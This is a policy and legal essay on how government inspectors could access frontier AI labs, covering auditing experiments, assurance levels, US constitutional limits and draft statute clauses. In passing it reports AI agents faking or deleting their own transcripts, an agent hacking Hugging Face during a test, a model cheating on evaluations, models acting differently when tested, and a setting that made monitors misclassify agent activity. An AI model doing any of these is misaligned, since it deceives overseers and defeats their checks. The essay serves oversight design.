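Inspectors can get white-box access through a special API while the weights stay on the lab's servers. They also need time. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones.

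### Experiments on how much access is enough

More access is not always worth the added risk. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, varying what each could access, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

The first was to measure the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Extra queries helped a good deal, but seeing inside the model helped little because the gap can be calculated from the outputs.

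In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes replied to a query with the model's response to a different query. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, however many queries they made. With full access to the internal layers, the average rose to roughly 0.7. Faking every intermediate step behind an answer is much harder than faking the answer alone. This is a strong argument for giving inspectors access to a model's internals when they suspect that a lab is doctoring results.

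The third task was to detect lies told by four language models. With 3,000 examples but no view inside the model, auditors scored 0.90. With 100 examples and a view of one internal layer, they scored 0.92, and with 3,000 examples and the same view, they scored 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. A law that granted access to only part of a model's internal activity could therefore give auditors most of the benefit for this task.

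The lie detectors worked well only on the kind of lie they were trained on. Their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds, so an inspector could not use such a detector to certify that a model is honest. The first two tasks also used tiny models, and none of the three tested the value of seeing weights or training data. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with access to both found a model's hidden objective and a team with only API access did not.

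### Records and the people who can explain them

The investigation of the Hugging Face hack shows that inspectors can learn a lot from records, but also how limited their access can be. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse the training data.

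OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this set, it used a simpler and broader search and supplied 1,196 more, including some duplicates. To check that the new set was reasonably complete, the investigators picked 100 random messages from a board where the AI agents had communicated, and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. An inspector can use the same method wherever two sets of records describe the same events.

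At an AI lab, both the staff and the model may falsify records. The agents looked for ways to fake or delete their own transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked actions. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique but could not rule out more successful tampering. An inspector therefore needs logs that the model cannot access and that show whether anyone has altered them.

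There were also too many records for the investigators to read themselves, so they had to delegate much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI provided. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model was misleading them. A government inspectorate would need its own budget for this work, and preferably a model from a different company.

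Staff can explain what the records leave out. Brundage and colleagues recommend interviews across several departments to learn how a lab makes decisions in practice, since what happens in the week before a release may differ greatly from the written policy. Inspectors should hold these interviews in private, as they do at nuclear plants.

Inspectors also need to examine security, including who can access the model weights and how the lab would detect a theft. A company may protect its public API well while leaving the servers that store the weights exposed. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters inspectors had tested.

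### Checking a lab's claim about a dangerous model

Suppose a lab reports that an unreleased model passed a test of its hacking ability. The model broke into a simulated bank network in 3 percent of attempts, below the lab's limit of 10 percent. The lab's engineers already use the model every day.

Inspectors must first confirm that the engineers are using the model that the lab tested, since the lab may have tested an early version and then trained it for another month. Inspectors can calculate a hash, a short code derived from the weights, for the tested copy and for the copy on the servers that staff use. If even one weight differs, the hashes will almost certainly differ. The hash does not cover each copy's instructions, filters and tools, so inspectors must compare those separately.

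An inspector can't establish that two copies of a model are the same just by sending both the same prompts. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no method based on software alone that reliably exposes a determined provider who swaps one model for another. Statistical tests become much weaker if the provider makes the swap for only a random share of requests. According to *CertClaim* (2026), existing tests either wrongly flag honest providers after permitted changes or miss models derived from the one the provider claims to be running.

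Better methods require the lab to prepare in advance. Some chips can run a program in a protected area and prove which code and weights they loaded. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider records hashes of intermediate results each time the model answers. An outsider later picks part of the calculation and repeats it on protected hardware. If the provider swapped the model, the results won't match.

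Inspectors next need to find out whether the lab reported the bad results. It might have run the test eight times and reported only the five runs with reassuringly low scores. Inspectors should ask for the log of every run, including abandoned ones, and compare it with computing records that the testing team does not control. Some missing runs will have innocent explanations, such as a crashed server. Inspectors can also read a random sample of full transcripts, repeat some of the tests, and ask the engineers privately whether anyone dropped a result.

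Outside evaluators have often had to take a lab's word on such matters. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence that its results for GPT-5 were not misleading. These answers are useful, but an inspector with access to the logs could verify them.

Finally, inspectors need to know whether the test was realistic. If each attempt is independent, an attacker with a 3 percent success rate who tries 100 times has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. More time or better tools might also raise the rate. OpenAI recommends that evaluators not present a score as the limit of what the model can do if the score is still improving with a larger budget. Inspectors should therefore rerun the test with more resources, without the safeguards, and after fine-tuning the model for hacking.

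They should also read the model's reasoning for signs that it cheated or deliberately did badly. Cheating can make a score almost meaningless, as it did in METR's tests in June 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so inspectors need records of real use. If the logs show the model breaking into a real system during ordinary work, its 3 percent score is weak evidence that it is safe.

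### Four levels of assurance

How much of this inspectors must do depends on how far they trust the lab. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier developers:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, some internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities and safeguard failures | Undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
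| 2 | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, staff interviews | Careless practices; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
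| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Inspectors would need about the second level to check the hacking claim at a careless but honest lab, and the third or fourth if the lab might be lying. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the fourth level infeasible with existing technology and the third very difficult at best. They hoped that both might be possible during 2027 with enough investment. Inspectors therefore can't yet meet a legal requirement for proof against every kind of deception.

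The costs are small for a company with billions in revenue. Finding qualified inspectors is harder, especially if they are barred from owning shares in the labs, because many experts in the field own some.

Physical visits are most useful at the fourth level. Inspectors who suspect a lab of hiding or tampering with chips can't rely on the lab's own computers to reveal it, so they have to inspect the data centre in person.

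### The risk of theft through inspectors

Labs can reasonably object that each inspector is another person whom a spy might bribe or hack. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use an unfiltered model to plan a cyberattack. They also note that even an honest evaluator who visits several labs may carry know-how between competitors. A government inspectorate would also hold notes on the weaknesses of every lab it visited, making it an attractive target.

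The main protection is for inspectors to work on the lab's own machines and let no copy of the model leave them. The lab can give inspectors accounts that expire automatically and show only what each person needs. The government can screen its staff and split the work so that few of them see everything. Companies negotiating a merger use similar "clean teams" to examine each other's secrets. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". The six days at OpenAI in 2026 showed it is feasible at least for reading transcripts and interviewing staff.

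These precautions can't stop an inspector from remembering what they saw. A training method that took a lab a year to discover may fit into two sentences. To protect secrets like that, the lab has to rely on careful selection of inspectors and legal penalties for leaks.

Working on the lab's machines also makes deception easier, because a lab that controls the computer can connect inspectors to a safer model. Protected hardware could solve both problems by hiding the weights from the inspectors and the tests from the lab, while proving which model is running. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

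### Who keeps the log of an inspection

A lab would want to record everything an inspector does so that it could detect theft, but that log would also reveal the inspector's tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that outside testers usually have to trust the company's claim that it isn't logging their queries. For this reason, some test creators are reluctant to run their most secret questions through a company's API. The European Commission can order a provider to turn off such logging, though this weakens security somewhat.

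As a compromise, the lab could monitor how much data leaves its machines without reading it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, while an inspector's notes and test scores might take up a few megabytes. A strict limit on outgoing data would therefore protect the weights without showing the lab the inspector's prompts.

An inspector could still take a short description of a trade secret, so somebody needs to keep a full log. An independent third party could hold the log in encrypted form and open it only if there were evidence of a leak. A collection of such logs from every lab would be worth stealing. To reduce that risk, the regulator and the lab could each hold half of the key, and a judge could order either of them to hand over its half.

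## Would the US Constitution allow entry to AI labs?

Inspectors with an administrative warrant could almost certainly enter an AI lab, and a judge could issue the warrant without evidence that the lab had broken the law. Their right to enter without a warrant is much less certain and depends on whether courts would treat frontier AI as a "closely regulated" industry. The U.S. Supreme Court has placed only four kinds of business in that category.

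The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. It also binds state inspectors. Other clauses of the Constitution limit what the government may do with a company's property and how it may collect fines.

### Seven cases on business inspections

In two 1967 cases, the Supreme Court held that inspectors who are refused entry need a warrant. A San Francisco tenant had turned away housing inspectors in *Camara v. Municipal Court*, and a warehouse owner had turned away a fire inspector in *See v. City of Seattle*. The Court made this warrant easier to get than a criminal one. Officials can get it without suspecting a violation at the address if they show that the address falls under a reasonable plan, such as one to inspect every warehouse in the city every two years.

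The first exception concerned liquor. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), federal tax agents who suspected a caterer of a violation asked to see its locked liquor storeroom. The company's president refused, so an agent broke the lock and they took away bottles. The Court accepted that Congress could give inspectors broad powers over liquor dealers, whom governments had supervised for centuries. But Congress had made refusing entry an offence, with a $500 penalty, and had not authorised inspectors to break in. The justices treated that as a deliberate choice, so agents without a warrant could have a dealer penalised for refusing entry but could not force their way in.

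Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented. He pointed out that the $500 fine for refusing entry was the price of four or five cases of spirits, so a dealer with a large illegal stock would rather pay it than open the storeroom.

Courts would probably give the same reading to an AI access law that punished refusal but did not mention force. That would matter less at a lab than at a liquor store, because officers who break down a lab's door still need the staff's cooperation to read its encrypted logs. A penalty is more useful than force for getting that cooperation.

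Two years later, in *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Court upheld a warrantless search of a pawnshop's locked storeroom. The owner had a federal licence to sell guns, and the Court reasoned that anyone who accepts such a licence knows that inspectors will come. Federal gun control was much newer than liquor control, but the Court did not consider that decisive.

The government then tried to extend the exception to nearly every workplace. In September 1975 an inspector from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, asked to see the working areas of a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had, and the inspector had no warrant, so Barlow refused. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Court sided with him. The safety law covered almost all employers, and the Court would not treat all American commerce as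 closely regulated. The law also left officials free to decide whom to inspect and when.

The Court treated mines differently in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). A federal inspector had come to a Wisconsin quarry to check whether the company had corrected 25 earlier violations. After about an hour, the company's president, Douglas Dewey, ended the inspection because the inspector had no warrant. The Court ruled for the government because the Mine Act, like a warrant, assured owners that the law authorised the search and that the inspector hadn't chosen the business arbitrarily. The Act fixed how often inspectors came, and mine operators could read the detailed standards they had to meet. It also forbade forced entry. If an owner refused an inspection, inspectors had to ask a court for an injunction, and the owner could use the hearing to argue that the search went too far or to ask the judge to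 protect trade secrets.

Quarries had come under federal inspection only in 1966. The Court answered that if the only test were how long an industry had been regulated, new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power could never face warrantless inspections, however carefully Congress designed them. Justice Potter Stewart, the only dissenter, objected that Congress could now remove protection from warrantless inspections one industry at a time, by calling any industry dangerous and regulating it heavily.

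*New York v. Burger* (1987) involved a Brooklyn junkyard where police officers, inspecting without a warrant, had found stolen cars and parts. New York's law on car dismantlers dated only from 1973, but the Court considered them a new branch of the old junk trade. It upheld the search and set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
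2. Warrantless inspections must be necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The statute must provide an adequate substitute for a warrant. It has to tell owners that inspections will happen and what they cover, and it has to limit inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

The most recent of the seven rulings, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), is the least favourable to inspectors. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck this down by five votes to four. It held that owners must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker, such as an administrative judge, review a demand before they face a penalty for refusing it, which lawyers call precompliance review.

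Los Angeles argued that hotels were closely regulated and so fell outside that rule. The majority replied that in 45 years the Court had recognised only four such industries: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required for most government inspection programs*, wrote that the decision appeared to narrow the exception for closely regulated industries.

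### Is frontier AI closely regulated?

Under current law, AI development probably isn't a "closely regulated" industry. New York junkyards were, and their owners had to register, pay a fee, record every vehicle, display a registration number and risk losing their licence. A developer covered by California's SB 53 needs no licence and publishes a safety framework that it wrote itself. Los Angeles hotels did need a licence and had to follow rules on taxes, prices and clean linen, but the *Patel* majority thought these requirements too ordinary to make hotels closely regulated.

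Congress could not make AI labs a closely regulated industry just by passing an access clause. Los Angeles did not argue that its inspection ordinance by itself made hotels closely regulated, and the Supreme Court majority called that wise. The clause would have to be part of a wider set of rules that set requirements for labs and made clear that inspectors would check compliance.

If Congress passed such rules, the government could reasonably argue that frontier AI is a closely regulated industry. The majority in *Patel* stressed that hotels pose no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". A model that can break into computer networks arguably does, and the passage about nuclear power in *Dewey* seems to fit such an industry well. Treating it that way would also affect only a handful of companies, whereas the Court feared that including hotels would let the exception swallow the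 rule.

Other judges have treated industries outside the Supreme Court's list as closely regulated. The list includes neither drug factories nor nuclear plants, but a federal appeals court accepted drug manufacturing as closely regulated in 1981.

A lab's lawyers would answer that most people use AI models for harmless work such as writing emails or code. The *Patel* majority dismissed concerns about crimes in hotel rooms for a similar reason, that almost any business can serve a criminal. The government could reply that the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face did so during a test, with no criminal customer involved. The lawyers would also point out that AI labs, unlike car dismantlers, are not a new branch of a closely regulated trade. American software companies have never had to expect safety inspectors.

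Lower courts settle these disputes one industry at a time. A Kansas law requires kennels to be ready for inspection within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. In June 2024 the Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, returned a challenge to warrantless inspections under that law to the trial court to decide whether the business was closely regulated. A summary by the Animal Legal & Historical Center lists factors that courts consider, including the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the rules are, whether other jurisdictions have similar ones, and the threat the business could pose. Of these, only the potential threat weighs strongly in favor of treating frontier AI as closely regulated.

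Labs would have allies if they challenged inspections. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argues in its *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* brief that a trial court read the exception too broadly and created a "novel threat" to companies' rights.

### An AI statute under the three conditions

Suppose Congress passes a law for companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Each company must register, list all its models, keep logs of how staff use them and meet published security standards. Inspectors visit every lab four times a year without warning or a warrant. They may examine the listed models and logs and question the people responsible for them.

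Even if a court agreed that these labs were closely regulated, the law would still have to meet the three conditions in *Burger*. It would easily meet the first, which requires a substantial government interest. If preventing car theft qualifies, preventing attacks on computer networks must too.

The second condition would be the hardest to meet. The government would argue that a lab could delete logs or suspend a model's internal deployment while officials were getting a warrant. The Court accepted similar arguments for mines, where operators can hide hazards quickly, and for junkyards, where stolen parts soon move on. But in *Patel* it rejected the argument that hotels would falsify their records, because police could get a warrant without telling the owner, or guard the records until a hearing. The small number of labs also weakens the government's case, since officials could easily get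 a warrant for every visit.

Congress could strengthen its case for entry by collecting evidence of concealment and recording it in the statute. The Supreme Court deferred to Congress on mine inspections partly because a Senate report had described the "notorious ease" of hiding hazards. Congress could similarly cite the AI agents that looked for ways to fake or delete their own transcripts.

The third condition depends on how the law is written. The Court accepted four visits a year for underground mines. Extra visits would be easier to defend if the law tied them to a defined event, such as a reported incident. The published standards would matter as much as the schedule, because the Court relied on mine operators knowing what inspectors would look for. If the law only required inspectors to check whether a model was "safe", a lab could fairly complain that it did not know what they were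 looking for.

A law that required continuous monitoring, for example by making labs send live logs to a regulator, could face two further objections. Both have been raised in lobster fishers' challenge to a Maine rule that puts GPS trackers on their boats. In a brief asking the Supreme Court to take the case, the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, argues that *Burger* permits warrantless inspections but "not warrantless surveillance". The Liberty Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, argues in its own brief that even closely regulated businesses may be entitled to precompliance review.

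### Getting a warrant without warning the lab

If the exception doesn't apply, officials can still ask a judge for an administrative warrant. They would show the judge a neutral plan, such as a schedule that covers every registered lab, and explain that this lab is due for a visit. The judge can grant the warrant *ex parte*, meaning without notifying the lab or hearing from it. The application takes some time, but if inspectors bring the warrant with them, the visit is as much of a surprise as one without a warrant, and entry isn't delayed.

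The delay is longer if officials wait for a refusal before applying to a court. OSHA took three months to go to court after Barlow turned its inspector away. A judge ordered him to admit the inspector on December 30, 1975, and he refused again in January. The Supreme Court decided the case more than two years later. OSHA could have moved faster, since the Court saw nothing to stop it from getting a warrant *ex parte* after a refusal and returning without notice.

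In the meantime, the evidence needs protection. The Court suggested in *Patel* that an officer could guard a hotel's register, but posting an officer at a lab wouldn't protect logs on servers in another state. The nearest equivalent is a duty to preserve evidence, like the one in EU competition law.

Warrants also restrict what inspectors may do once inside. The Court noted in *Barlow's* that the limits of a search matter particularly when it covers documents, so a warrant for an AI lab should name the models and types of log that inspectors may examine. Those logs may contain customers' private conversations. Hans (2018), in *Curing Administrative Search Decay*, objected that regulators were already collecting more data on individuals than ever from companies such as Uber and Airbnb "under the guise of regulatory oversight". A warrant could require the lab to remove customers' names before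 inspectors read the logs.

Officials can't use an administrative warrant to avoid the stricter rules for criminal searches. In May 2025 a federal court in Texas refused to issue one for an immigration raid on a workplace, according to Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant*. If inspectors came to a lab to gather evidence for a prosecution they had already planned, the lab's lawyers would cite that ruling.

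Officials may not need a warrant if they only want documents. They can issue an administrative subpoena, a written demand that needs no judge's approval in advance, as long as the company can challenge it before paying any penalty. A 2002 government report counted about 335 federal powers to issue such subpoenas.

### Property and trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court applied this to a right of entry. California had let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, and the Court ruled that the state had taken the growers' right to keep people out.

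The Court said that a search that is reasonable under the Fourth Amendment is not a taking, because owners never had a right to exclude an official conducting one. It added that the government may usually require access for health and safety inspections as a condition of granting a permit, licence or registration, and its examples included drug factories and nuclear materials. An AI lab inspection that is reasonable under the Fourth Amendment would therefore probably not be a taking. A law that sent in private auditors instead of officials would be more open to legal challenge, since a lab could compare them to the union organisers.

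Information that inspectors collect can also be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the use and disclosure of test data it had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its products. The Court held that trade secrets could be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that the outcome depended on what protection the law offered when the company submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality, so breaking that guarantee could require compensation. After 1978 the statute set out in advance how the agency might use and disclose the data, and a company that still applied for registration had accepted those terms.

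An inspector who reads a lab's training methods and keeps them secret leaves their value intact. If an access law promised confidentiality and the government later gave the methods to rival developers, it might owe the lab billions of dollars under the Takings Clause. The lab could not normally use the clause to stop the disclosure, because the remedy for a taking is money.

The pesticide maker got permission to sell in return for its data. In 2015 the Court refused to extend that reasoning to raisin growers. It distinguished raisins, a healthy snack, from hazardous pesticides, and held that selling them was not a special benefit for which the government could demand property. An AI lab would argue that its models are more like raisins than pesticides, and the government would argue the opposite. The government's argument would be weakest for a model used only internally, because without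 a licence or registration scheme the lab would get nothing in return for access.

### Juries and fines

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its in-house judges to impose civil penalties for fraud. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling might threaten more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose penalties.

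In June 2026 the Court showed one way to keep such penalties. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined four phone companies over their handling of customers' location data, including about $57 million for AT&T. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the justices upheld the FCC's procedure, by eight votes to one, because its orders don't bind anyone. A company may decline to pay, and the Justice Department then has five years to sue. At trial, a jury considers the evidence afresh. Until the government wins, the company owes no interest, and the FCC can't use the unpaid fine against it.

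This would weaken a daily fine for refusing an inspection. A lab could refuse in January, finish its project in March and face a jury two years later. The jury might still make it pay for every day of refusal, but only if the Justice Department had decided to sue.

An agency might avoid the jury requirement. The Court has let agencies impose penalties without a jury for breaches of some modern regulations, where the government's claim is unlike any traditional lawsuit. A penalty for turning away an inspector has no obvious counterpart in older lawsuits, but the Court warned in *Jarkesy* against reading this exception broadly. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would invite a dispute over the exception because it doesn't specify who imposes its daily fine.

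Courts have traditionally issued injunctions without juries, so an order to admit inspectors or to stop using a model avoids most of the jury-trial problem. A company that defies a court order can be held in contempt. But the government can't punish a company for insisting on a warrant it is entitled to. If frontier AI is not a closely regulated industry, an American version of the adulteration rule could apply to a lab only if it turned away inspectors who had a warrant.

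The Court has also held, since 1908, that the government may not set penalties so high that nobody dares to challenge a law in court. A lab could challenge a fine on this ground if it grew by millions a day while a judge considered the lab's objection, unless the judge could suspend the fine.

### Which designs would survive a challenge

| Design | Likely objection | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Written demand for records, with a hearing before any penalty | The demand is too broad | Safe |
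| Surprise visit with a warrant obtained in advance | The plan for choosing labs isn't neutral, or the warrant is too vague | Safe |
| Court order to admit inspectors, backed by contempt | The inspection exceeds the statute | Safe, but slower and with notice to the lab |
| Fine that the lab owes only after a jury trial | The amount is excessive | Fairly safe |
| Scheduled visits to registered labs without a warrant | Frontier AI isn't closely regulated, or warrants would work as well | Uncertain |
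| Continuous access to a lab's live logs without a warrant | This is surveillance, not inspection | Uncertain |
| Fine that an agency imposes and collects itself | The lab has a right to a jury | Doubtful |
| Visits without a warrant whenever officials choose | Officials have too much discretion | Likely to fail |

Warrantless entry would save officials little work. Four visits a year to each of six labs would require 24 warrants, only twice as many as the FDA sought in fiscal year 1988. By getting warrants, the government would avoid a constitutional case that could delay its first inspection by years.

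## What should an access law for frontier AI contain?

An access law for frontier AI should let government inspectors visit every leading lab unannounced, examine any model the lab is training or using, and have a court stop the lab from using a model it won't show them. No country has such a law. The draft clauses below suit the United States, where most of the leading labs are. They rely on warrants because a court might strike down visits without them.

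Published proposals already contain many parts of such a law. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a lab. Every frontier company would have to give these evaluators "roughly employee-like access", according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and plan to regulate AI, but Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed.

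Labs can arrange such access themselves, and some have begun to. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these fall short of the pledge. Voluntary access also puts the labs that grant it at a disadvantage, because they risk embarrassment and lawsuits that other labs avoid by keeping evaluators out (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). A law requiring access would expose every lab to the same risk.

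### Covering the developer instead of the model

> Clause 1. This Act applies to any company that has begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It covers all the company's models, whether or not the company sells them, and every place where the company or a contractor trains, stores or runs them.

The Mine Act opens "any" mine to inspectors, and this clause likewise opens all of a lab's work. The main alternative is to cover particular models, as the Hawley-Blumenthal and Warner bills do, but that invites disputes about when a modified model becomes a new one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that even rules covering internal deployment leave unclear which modifications require a fresh assessment. If the law covers the developer, inspectors don't have to settle that question before they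 look. The clause names contractors because the nuclear rule's wording would not clearly let inspectors into a rented data centre.

The $1 billion threshold comes from the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill that relies on private auditors. Under that bill, the closest scrutiny applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Clause 1 has no revenue test because such a test would exclude a young lab with billions from investors but few sales, however dangerous its models.

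A spending threshold also answers the objection that inspections would burden small developers. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin praised the bill for covering only a handful of companies and leaving startups alone.

A small team may one day build a dangerous model cheaply. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require Congress to approve a new definition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Both rules stop regulators from gradually extending their own reach, but they also leave out dangerous models that are cheaper to build. A better rule would let the inspectorate add a developer after a hearing if tests show that its model is as dangerous as those the law already covers.

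### Public inspectors with outside specialists

> Clause 2. Officers of a public inspectorate may enter, with specialists the inspectorate appoints. A levy on covered labs pays for both. Nobody may inspect a lab while holding shares in any covered lab, or work for a covered lab within a year of inspecting one.

This clause follows drug law in combining government officers with accredited private inspectors. But a lab could not choose its own inspector, as some device makers can.

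The main alternative is to leave inspection to private organisations. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed in June 2026 that each frontier developer engage at least one independent evaluator. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report to the company and the department at least every six months. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

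In *Send Them In*, Leicht gives four reasons to use outside organisations. They have expertise that the government lacks, and they could work for whichever department ends up in charge of AI policy. Lab staff already trust them and might stop talking if officials joined the conversation. Finally, Leicht thinks that putting government officials inside private companies, as the Chinese Communist Party does, is too intrusive.

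*Who Can Say No?* (2026) raises a strong objection to relying on evaluators alone. Bank supervision works because a bank can't stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with, and because supervisors can escalate from a question to an order and ultimately freeze a product. An evaluator with a desk and a right to publish has none of these advantages. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, similarly warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if labs can disregard the findings.

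Under Clause 2, the outsiders provide their expertise but work for the government. Officials stay in charge of entry because a court might treat compulsory access for private auditors as a taking of property.

Finding enough inspectors will be difficult. Most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the labs that build them, and nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go into the private sector, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that governing so few firms does not require a massive increase in state capacity. Sending a team of eight to each of six labs for three weeks, four times a year, would take 576 person-weeks, or about 13 full-time inspectors. Doubling that number to allow for preparation and reports, and stationing two more inspectors at each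 lab, would bring the total to about 38. The inspectorate could afford to pay so few people well above normal government salaries.

Inspectors who hope for a job at a lab may go easy on it. Charnock and colleagues note that certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year after leaving their post before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Clause 2 applies the same wait to inspectors but extends it to every covered lab, including those they didn't inspect, which also makes it harder for an inspector to sell one lab's secrets to another. The ban may put off good applicants, so the inspectorate should pay former inspectors during that year. Leicht suggests rotating evaluators but expects some blind spots to remain.

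### Regular visits without warning

> Clause 3. The inspectorate must fully inspect each lab at least four times a year, on irregular dates. It must also inspect a lab after a serious incident, after a worker's signed complaint, and when the lab begins its largest training run so far. It must station two inspectors at each lab, and neither may serve there for more than two years. Clause 4. Nobody may warn a lab's staff that inspectors are coming, or change a model's instructions, tools or permissions because of a visit.

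The fixed number of visits, taken from the Mine Act, would prevent a future agency from cutting inspections as the NRC has. Inspecting only for cause would be cheaper, but officials would often learn of a problem only after it had done harm. Even the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports might be too infrequent, because a lab could train a model, use it and replace it between two reports.

Training is a new trigger for inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends testing models during training and afterwards, to find threats earlier. Amodei's plan would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or deploys one internally. If labs had to send these assessments to the inspectorate, the inspectorate would know when to inspect.

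The law needs to provide for both visiting and stationed inspectors. A METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents in March 2026 and found that changing a single setting made the company's systems misclassify the agents' activity, so monitors were much less likely to check it. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Stationed inspectors have time to acquire that knowledge, but they are more likely than visiting teams to become friends with the staff.

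A permanent government presence is the part of clause 3 most open to constitutional challenge. Congress should make accepting it a condition of registration and provide that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes that requirement down.

Clause 4 combines the mine and nuclear bans on warnings and extends them to AI agents. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so telling it about an inspection could undermine the inspection, just as phoning a mine foreman could. The British code's 48 hours' notice would be more convenient for the lab but would give its staff two days to edit logs. Europe already allows surprise inspections for some AI products. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that national authorities there may enter business premises unannounced.

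Inspectors should arrive with a warrant, and the lab should keep a room and computer accounts ready for them, so that they don't lose the first day to paperwork. Banks inspected by the European Central Bank must similarly provide lockable offices, workstations and read-only access to relevant systems.

### Access to models, records and people

> Clause 5. Inspectors may examine, on the lab's own machines, any model or relevant record that any employee can access. They may copy records but not model weights. Clause 6. A lab must keep, for two years, logs of each model's internal use and a copy of every model version that staff used in their work or tested for dangerous abilities. Clause 7. Inspectors may question any worker in private. Contracts may not forbid workers to answer, and employers may not punish them for answering.

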